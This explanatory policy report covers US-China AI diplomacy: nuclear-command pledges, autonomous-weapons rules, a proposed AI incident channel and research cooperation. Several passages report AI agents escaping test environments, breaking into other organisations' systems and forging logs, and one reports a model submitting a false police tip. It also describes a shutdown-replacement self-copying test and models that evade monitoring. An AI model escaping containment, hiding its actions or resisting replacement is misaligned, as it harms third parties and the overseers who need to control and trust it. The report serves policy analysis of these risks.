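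The sentence has a loophole even for the one step it clearly covers. A leader could sign a standing order in peacetime that lets a computer launch if an attack destroys the capital. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Lima wording does not specify when the human has to decide, though most people would not call a fully automatic version "human control".

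### A decision made in minutes

Suppose a satellite picks up heat that could come from missile launches, and an AI system identifies it as an attack. Intercontinental missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, but after the checks and briefing, the president has six minutes left to decide. The system recommends a strike on the enemy's remaining missiles. An aide explains that the system recognizes 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for only one harmless event in 1,000. The president approves the strike after four minutes.

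These figures are invented, but they show how easily a good system can mislead someone in a hurry. Real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose that one suspicious event in 10,000 is a real attack:

- Among a million such events, 100 are real, and the system correctly flags 99 of them.
- The other 999,900 are harmless, and the system wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.
- An alarm is therefore real in 99 cases out of about 1,099, or 9% of the time.

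The president heard "99%" and ordered a nuclear strike, though there was only a 9% chance that the attack was real. If a radar system with the same accuracy and unrelated errors had also detected missiles, the chance would have risen to about 99%. Waiting a few minutes for the radar would have helped the president more than any advice about targets. But if one AI model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could corrupt both, and the second alarm would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

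On a literal reading, the president has kept the Lima pledge, because a human made the decision and could have refused. The president is in control in a useful sense if they understand how often the alarm is wrong, have evidence from outside the system, and hear waiting presented as a serious option. But with only six minutes and one recommendation, they are mostly approving a decision the system has already made.

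The missiles' flight time, not AI, sets the deadline. A president relying on human advisers in 1983 would have had just as little time, and tired officers also make mistakes. A good AI warning system could strengthen human control by rejecting false alarms early, leaving more of the half hour for thought. The danger is that a military might use the time saved to respond faster.

### Cyber operations and conventional weapons

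Sullivan warns that as both militaries use more AI and make decisions faster, an AI-powered system could accidentally start a conflict or a catastrophic escalation. Such an accident could easily begin outside the nuclear forces. For example, an American AI agent exploring a Chinese military network for intelligence might disable a server by mistake. If the server also carries missile warnings, Chinese officers might think someone is blinding them before an attack.

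The Lima sentence does not apply to that intrusion, which involved no decision to use a nuclear weapon. Bessent's version probably does not apply either. Spying on a network is not obviously a "military operation", let alone a major one, and a human may well have started the agent and then left it to work.

Conventional weapons raise a similar problem. A general might approve an attack by drones that then choose their own targets for three days. Because a human approved the launch, both countries could still say they had kept the Shenzhen understanding.

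### The two countries' policies on autonomous weapons

Neither country's published policy would forbid those drones. The US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

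The word "appropriate" gives the department broad discretion, and the directive does not require a human to approve each shot. Its main safeguard is that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including some systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The directive does not apply to cyber tools.

China has published diplomatic papers on autonomous weapons but no comparable rule for its own forces. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It described the unacceptable kind by five features:

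- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its operation.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and can develop in ways that people did not expect.

Hardly any military would want a weapon that meets the Chinese definition, which doesn't cover a drone with an off switch. Breaking Defense calls the definition "uniquely narrow" and points out that it lets China support a ban while exempting the vast majority of autonomous systems an army might build.

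The American policy thus defines autonomous weapons broadly but restricts them weakly, while the Chinese proposal would strictly ban very few weapons. For example, a drone might circle an area for two hours, find enemy radars and attack them without human approval, while its operator could still recall it. Washington would call it an autonomous weapon and send it for review, and Beijing would probably not count it among the weapons it wants to ban, so both could end up using it.

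RSIS notes that the United States and China both supported the 11 guiding principles that governments adopted at the UN talks in 2019, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But when a UN committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, the United States voted in favor, Russia voted against, and China was one of eight countries that abstained. A supporter of the resolution told Breaking Defense that China disagreed with parts of it on characteristics and definitions. The American vote came under Biden, so it is a poor guide to what the Trump administration would support.

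Experts outside government are trying to narrow the gap. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. These experts would help a great deal if they could get both sides to apply their definitions to the same ten weapons and publish the answers.

### Whether the pledges were cheap

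The Lima understanding is open to the criticism that it required no concessions from either side. No leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, least of all a leader who holds that power personally. The United States already had a policy of human control. Sullivan concedes that the statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", and he told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either military changed anything because of the statement.

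He replies that no agreement with the Chinese government on serious security matters is easy. The length of the negotiation supports him, but it shows that the statement was politically difficult for Beijing, mainly because of Russia and a general suspicion of American proposals. It does not show that China gave up a capability it wanted.

Commitments that require little of either military can also be easier to agree on. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argued before the Beijing meeting that the two sides could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing would regard any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which it distrusts. If so, a pledge that required neither military to give up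 any capability may have been the only kind possible in 2024.

There is little evidence so far that such pledges lead to regular talks. Sullivan presented Lima as a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety, but the two governments did not resume official AI talks until Mythos had alarmed Washington. Similarly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and then signed two agreements within nine months. Governments seem to start talking regularly about catastrophic risks mostly after a close call, and China has not had a comparable scare.

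The argument about norms is stronger, because a promise that requires no change today may restrain a government later. Faster missiles could shorten the time for a decision from half an hour to ten minutes, and a general might then argue that only a computer can respond in time. An official who wanted to refuse could point to the president's public statement. The Lima understanding also put pressure on Moscow. Britain and France had joined the American commitment in 2022, so after Lima, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not accepted the principle.

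The Shenzhen understanding has less of this value while Bessent's account is the only record of it. Because Beijing has never published the promise, Chinese officials can't cite it and American officials can't accuse China of breaking it. Putting it in writing would help. Extending the Lima sentence to warning and assessment, as the Seoul blueprint did, would be a better test of both governments, because each military would have to keep people in jobs it might want to automate.

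## How a channel for AI incidents would work

A quick and believable message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating a stray American AI agent as an attack. The incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 would carry such messages. By December 5, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

### What the two governments have described

On September 20, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to other cross-border activities and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

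The presidents endorsed a channel within days, but its working rules were apparently still undecided. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reports that in early October Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to one. Bessent said his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological threats.

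Bessent gave his fullest public description of the channel in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the passage on the channel. It would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

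In September, the test for whether an incident fell within scope was whether it could affect national security. The later test is whether it is serious and whose model it involves. Suppose someone in Brazil altered a downloaded Chinese model and used it to attack a bank in New York. The attack could well affect American national security, but it is unclear whether the model would still count as China's, and Beijing might not know about the attack.

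Bessent seems particularly worried about cases like this. He told Axios that the Chinese hadn't realized how powerful their open models were, and that anyone in the world could import something "80%, 90% as powerful" as an American model, without guardrails. (He also has a commercial reason to criticize these models, since they compete with American ones.)

Public statements leave out who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify and what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out a week after the speech. They also don't cover whether the recipient must reply, or whether it may pass the warning to its military. Officials may have settled some of this privately.

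### From a company's logs to the other capital

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets out of its test environment and into a Chinese port operator's computers. A warning would have to pass through six steps and could fail at any of them.

Before a company can send a warning, it has to notice the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the police complained that it took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The agents that hacked Hugging Face that month forged logs, so even a company that looks carefully may see a false record. The port operator could easily notice before the developer does, so Beijing needs to be able to ask "Is this yours?" through the channel as well as receive warnings.

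Sometimes the evidence is outside the country whose model was involved. Bessent told Axios about an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company.

Next, the company has to tell its government. Because federal reviews of models are voluntary, officials could learn of an escape late or from the news. California's 2025 law on frontier models, as passed, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is too long when an agent is still inside a port's computer systems.

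China has faster rules for some related problems. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. But Chinese officials have been slow to pass bad news upwards, as they were during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. A company that had embarrassed the government might also hope to fix the problem quietly.

Washington then has to decide whether to tell Beijing. The Treasury runs the talks, but the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department would all have a stake in the decision. Someone would also have to confirm that the intrusion was an accident. If a Treasury official told Beijing that a runaway agent was responsible and it turned out to be an American spying operation, Beijing would have little reason to believe the next message. The people on duty therefore need access to closely guarded secrets, or a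 fast way to reach someone who has it.

The message itself can be short. It might cover:

- which model is involved and what it can do;
- when the incident began and which systems it has reached;
- whether the company has stopped the agent;
- how the recipient can recognize and remove it;
- when the next update will come.

Export rules could delay incident reports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), American controls cover some AI technology, and two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's control list, partly because AI could escape control. The ministries say normal international exchanges could continue, but an engineer might still have to wait for a lawyer's approval before describing how an agent behaved. The two governments could avoid this delay by approving a standard form in advance.

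The check is probably the hardest step, because an intelligence service caught inside a Chinese port would also have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The fourth item on the list, the means of finding and removing the agent, would help more than sincere wording. A government that was spying would be reluctant to hand over that information because it would lose its access, while a government dealing with an accident would lose very little. Beijing could test the information on its own computers within hours, without having to trust the other government.

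Finally, both sides have to respond sensibly. The company should shut the agent down, and the port should remove it without disconnecting every crane. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarized by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical event for an attack. A warning could even make that mistake more likely if it arrived before the port had noticed anything and an official assumed the worst.

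### What older crisis lines teach

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph runner. The hotline carried text, not voice, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave the reader time to translate and think. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so both governments knew the line worked and somebody was reading it.

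The hotline's use in June 1967 closely parallels the port example. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and could have thought that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

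The 1963 agreement created a line but didn't specify when anyone had to use it. A second agreement, in September 1971, filled that gap for nuclear accidents. Each side promised to notify the other immediately in three situations:

- An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.
- Its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, and this could create such a risk.
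- It saw signs of interference with those warning systems or their communications, with the same possible result.

If a weapon was involved, its owner also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Each side had to announce in advance any missile test that would cross its borders toward the other.

An AI channel could copy several features of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. The agreement described events that a duty officer could recognize, and it included unexplained ones, so neither side had to wait until it was certain what had happened. It also required the weapon's owner to act after sending the message. For AI, that might mean shutting down the agent and revoking its passwords. The 1971 agreement was legally binding, which the Trump administration doesn't want for AI, but two governments can use good definitions in an unsigned text.

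The American record with Beijing is much less encouraging. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing there. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined and later said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for the call.

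Many American analysts conclude that Beijing treats conversation as a favor it can withhold. A more sympathetic explanation is that Chinese officials can't say anything in a crisis until the top leaders have decided on a position. Either way, a channel that depends on someone answering a phone is unreliable. A written warning avoids much of the problem, because a Chinese engineer can read and act on it before Beijing has decided whether to speak to Washington. An automatic receipt would be enough to show that it had arrived.

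An agreement to talk also takes time to have any effect. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, progress on reopening military communications had been slow since Biden and Xi agreed to it at Woodside.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They want a standing dialogue on AI incidents along the same lines.

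This seems right for ordinary years. But Beijing canceled the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. The two governments could agree now to keep the incident channel open even if the AI dialogue or the trade talks that include it break down.

Lawfare's article suggests a simpler option, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. That would save time, but these hotlines include military lines that have failed before, and the officer who answers may know nothing about a company's model.

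### Agents that escaped their tests

No channel existed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had broken into other organizations' systems. During a training and evaluation exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

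The Australian case probably wouldn't have passed the national security test for an alert, at least for China, because the victim was an American ally and nobody was hurt. It would count under "serious incidents involving its models" if "serious" includes getting into a foreign government's computers. The US could tell Australia directly, but a two-member channel wouldn't help a third country without close ties to the developer's government.

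Beijing had a stronger reason to want to know about the intrusion at Hugging Face, where Chinese companies publish their open-weight models. Chinese engineers would have wanted to know quickly whether the intruders had altered any of those models.

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose thresholds for identifying incidents in which countries have to coordinate to contain the harm. The thresholds would also cover patterns of incidents. This matters here because each intrusion looked fairly minor alone, but several in one summer, at two leading companies, suggested that test environments were failing to contain agents. Each country could send an immediate alert only when an agent had reached the other country or might spread there, and report other incidents in a periodic summary.

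A channel should handle escapes like these reasonably well if the company notices them. Neither government wants a stray agent in anyone's network, and the companies published their accounts anyway, so an earlier private message would have revealed little. It would mainly have saved time, and it would have let Washington state officially that the intrusions were accidents.

### A discovery that is also an advantage

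Cryptography is a much harder test. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that protect the internet. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies told the American government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers.

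Washington also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. There is no public sign that Washington privately warned Beijing.

It may not have owed one, since no model is known to have escaped or malfunctioned and this may not count as an "incident". But a flaw in widely used encryption could do more damage than the summer's intrusions, to Chinese banks as well as American ones.

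A useful warning would give away an advantage. If Washington named a weak algorithm, Chinese mathematicians would know where to look and could point their own AI models at it. Chinese agencies would also change their encryption, and American intelligence might lose a chance to read their messages. The US government already has an internal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, but it is hard to imagine officials choosing to tell Beijing first.

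Staying silent is also risky. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group could do the same, and it might be Chinese or criminal. Banks also depend on each other across borders, so damage in one country could spread to others. And if Beijing later learned that Washington had used such a flaw against it while promising prompt warnings, it would probably stop trusting the channel for accidents as well.

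One way to reduce the conflict is to recommend the remedy without describing the flaw. Advice to move to post-quantum encryption sooner than planned gives defenders something to act on while revealing relatively little to attackers. The two companies have done roughly this by saying publicly that they have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Such advice is less helpful in China, which requires its own encryption algorithms for many purposes and has been working on separate post-quantum standards. Nobody outside a small circle knows whether the Chinese algorithms share the weakness.

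It may be more honest to exclude discoveries from the channel explicitly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that the channel carry only technical information about incidents and give neither side an advantage. Washington could then stay silent about encryption without breaking a promise. The channel would miss some of the most dangerous things AI can produce, but a narrower promise that both governments might keep is better than one that each will break whenever the stakes are high.

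### Objections and possible answers

Some people worry that frequent false alarms would lead officials to ignore warnings, or to react to something harmless. Raising the threshold for sending an alert would reduce the number of alerts but delay the real ones. It might be better to have two kinds of message. An inquiry would mean "we see something odd and don't know what it is", and an alert would mean that the sender had confirmed an incident. The sender of either would have to follow up within a fixed time, even if only to withdraw the message.

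A more serious objection is that the channel could be used to gather intelligence. Every alert reveals something about the model's abilities, and a recipient could ask follow-up questions for reasons unrelated to safety. A fixed form for alerts would help, as would a right to decline questions without giving a reason. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those. Some leakage is unavoidable, since even the timing of an alert reveals roughly how quickly the sender detected the problem.

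Fear of blame could also discourage reporting. A government that sends an alert admits that one of its companies has lost control of something, and the company may face lawsuits or angry customers. Aviation offers a partial model. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The two governments could similarly agree not to publicize each other's alerts or treat them as admissions of liability.

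But that protection has limits. Neither president can stop a court from hearing a case brought by the owner of a damaged port. Victims also have a fair claim to know what happened to them, so confidentiality should probably expire once the danger has passed.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also proposes making the arrangement entirely voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. This makes it easier to agree on, but either country could also more easily ignore it during a serious incident. A reasonable middle course might be to require warnings about only one or two kinds of event, such as an AI agent active inside the other country's critical infrastructure.

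Armed forces will not want to describe their AI systems to a rival, so military incidents will presumably go through the separate crisis arrangements the two militaries are planning. But in the first hour of an incident, nobody may know whether an AI agent is civilian or military, so officers on the military line need to be able to reach officials on the civilian one.

The public cannot tell whether a confidential channel works. The governments could publish a yearly count of tests, inquiries and alerts without describing any of them. They could also hold unannounced drills. For example, Washington might send Beijing a message about a fictional escaped AI agent at three in the morning on a Chinese public holiday and measure how long it took for someone who understood the message to reply.

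## What researchers in both countries can share

An incident channel carries warnings after something has gone wrong. Researchers could help prevent some failures by sharing what they know about making AI safe, and many already do. But the same knowledge can make a rival's models more capable or expose secrets.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models follow human wishes more closely, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Testing has a similar side effect, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.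 Both testers and developers still use this technique.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. American engineers could explain the locks without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety techniques are often part of how a developer trains a model, so they are harder to share without also revealing training methods.

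### A test for what to share

Bucknall and colleagues propose checking any joint project for four risks:

- It could speed up AI progress everywhere, including progress in dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

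They then rate four areas of research. Verification covers ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or the computers used to build or run it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as company safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing power. Evaluations test what models can do or tend to do.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Chance to do harm |
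|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, though they don't advise against the other two areas. No rating is higher than "moderate", which may surprise people who regard any AI research with China as dangerous. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and a security agency might give higher ones.

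The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, which limits how governments can use the ranking. Protocols score well because they mostly record what both sides already know, so exchanging them may teach neither side much. They can still be useful. The incident channel, for example, needs a common definition of an "AI incident", and sharing one would give away almost nothing.

### Three possible projects

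The ratings cover broad areas, so a particular project may be safer or riskier than its category. The judgments below address the four risks for each of three projects that negotiators might consider.

Researchers in both countries could share a test for loss of control. Testers might put a model in a sealed copy of a company's network, let it come across evidence that it will be replaced, and see whether it copies itself to another server. Explaining this setup and the scoring rules reveals little about any particular model. The techniques for getting a model to perform at its best are the sensitive part, and each side could keep those to itself.

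Publishing too much could also spoil the test, because models may learn to recognize it from the published text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes models that undermine oversight as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being watched. The two countries could agree on the design and then write their own secret versions. They could cooperate more closely on tests of whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent, which Bucknall and colleagues think carry less risk than joint tests of the models themselves.

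Researchers in both countries can share methods for checking compliance. An agreement that limits AI training would need some way to confirm how much computing power a developer had used, and research on this should barely improve anyone's models. The main danger is that one side hides a flaw in the method and later uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

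Openness may not be enough when the method depends on hardware. The United States requires H200 chips to pass through its territory for testing, which increased Chinese worries about tampering and backdoors, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Beijing would probably distrust an American monitoring device for the same reason, so Chinese engineers would have to be involved from the start.

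**Results on biological misuse** are the hardest of the three to share because a leak could help a terrorist as well as a rival. Suppose a study finds that novices complete 40% of a laboratory task with a model's help and 25% without it. Those figures would help a Chinese regulator decide whether a similar model needs stronger safeguards. The prompts that worked and the steps where the model helped most would mainly help an attacker.

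The two governments could exchange the size of the effect, the level of risk they consider unacceptable and the safeguards that worked, but neither could fully check the other's figures without the dangerous details. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of Casper and Mindermann's priorities, is easier to discuss because no one has to describe a model. Casper and Mindermann also want developers to share filters that remove weapons material from training data, although a detailed list of what to remove would itself show which documents are most dangerous.

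### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Some of the same researchers looked for common ground in existing documents from both countries. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, draft laws by scholars, company white papers and reports on new models. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country told its own people.

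Researchers read every document line by line in its original language and collected 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then graded the overlap on each subject. Two authors graded independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how often its coders agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
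| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agree most strongly about ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, they used similar words for different concerns. In American documents, the concern was whether a model made building a weapon easier than the internet already had. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content along with gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

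These findings are now dated for both countries. The team collected its documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from Biden's order on AI, which Trump later revoked. China has since published Framework 2.0, which includes warnings about weapons and loss of control. The two countries' documents may therefore overlap more on severe risk than they did, even though American policy now focuses more narrowly on hacking.

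Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different forum for each kind of subject. Governments would discuss tests with national security implications and how to keep models away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability and other product safety issues. An industry coalition that works on labeling AI-generated content could bring in Chinese companies. Unofficial talks would explore newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI. This division seems sensible because officials, unlike academics, can decide which secrets to reveal.

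### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, and it was still ahead in 2022, the latest year with complete data. Most American papers on AI safety, however, have no foreign co-author.

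The best-known unofficial talks on severe risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, organizes the dialogues. Each meeting has produced a statement, and the demands in these statements have changed considerably.

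| Meeting | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should treat AI safety as a "global public good", prepare for emergencies together and require developers to show that their systems are safe |
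| Shanghai, July 2025 | States should set red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate |
| London, 2026 | States should recognize AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them together |

The spending demand comes from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, summarizes the next three statements. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement suggested denying market access to those who break global standards.

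The London statement is closer to what officials were already discussing. It says that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists present this as a warning about biological misuse and loss of control, which they expect to become urgent later.

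The scientists at these meetings have unusually good access to senior Chinese officials. They presented their statements to such officials after the Beijing and Shanghai sessions. In Shanghai, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The organizers describe no similar meetings in Washington, and all five dialogues took place outside the United States.

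### Singapore and other meetings

Singapore's government brought together a broader group in April 2025, at a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) then set out a research agenda in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They also described "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little harm to their own interests. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange safety information.

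The 2026 edition followed a second conference in May and involved 13 countries. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The British, Japanese and Korean testing institutes and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, also took part. No contributor came from the American testing body, although one, Elham Tabassi of Brookings, used to work on AI at NIST.

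Contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any company or government. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the case for research as the main remedy, because a joint research program would do little about a company that already knows the methods but finds them too expensive.

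The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are older than either series and cover a more sensitive subject, AI in national security. Outsiders learn little about the discussions beyond occasional publications, such as the paired American and Chinese papers on human control of military AI. This privacy probably makes participants franker, but it also makes the talks' influence very hard to judge.

On March 10, 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A delegation from the forum also visited Tsinghua that month. On August 25, about 40 officials, scholars and business figures met in Beijing for a track 1.5 dialogue hosted by the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society. Feng (2026) reported in *Third China-US Track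 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* that AI was one of several subjects. This meeting can't have prompted the government dialogue on AI, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to open it.

The same people are involved in much of this work, so when these documents agree, they do not independently confirm each other. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both 2025 papers and worked for the Safe AI Forum. Bengio co-wrote one of those papers, helped found the dialogues, sits on the Singapore steering committee and chairs the International AI Safety Report.

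### Whether any of this changed an official text

There is no public proof that unofficial talks changed a particular American or Chinese official text. Among international texts, the strongest candidate for such influence is the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, which warns about models that deceive people or copy themselves. The scientists in Beijing had named both behaviors as red lines two months earlier. But Western developers and testers were already worried about these behaviors. China also did not sign the Seoul statement, although its officials had welcomed the Beijing one.

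In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment saw signs in a speech by Xi that experts in the China AI Safety and Development Association might be influencing the leadership's thinking. Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he made his first known mention of loss of control over AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant the same thing by it as scientists do. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's remarks had used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgment and power.

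Even if Xi did pick up the concern from scientists, international meetings may not have been necessary, because Chinese leaders can hear the argument from their own experts. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, later warned publicly about AI that improves itself beyond human control.

Officials can also influence researchers. Bessent was talking about keeping models from non-state actors in mid-May 2026, almost three weeks before Tsinghua announced the London statement on much the same danger. The 2023 demand for a third of research budgets would be the easiest to trace because it is so specific, but no agreement between the two governments includes it.

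It may be too strict to judge these talks by whether they change a text, since people on each side also learn from them whom to call and which words cause trouble. China Focus argues that research cooperation has survived and even intensified while the two governments have failed to coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. This cooperation is useful preparation for official talks but can't replace them.

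### What the two testing bodies may do

The American body, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has the better access to frontier models. It can evaluate models before and after release and do targeted research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The policy database Digital Policy Alert records that by May 2026 the body had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and could work in classified settings. Developers decide whether to act on its findings.

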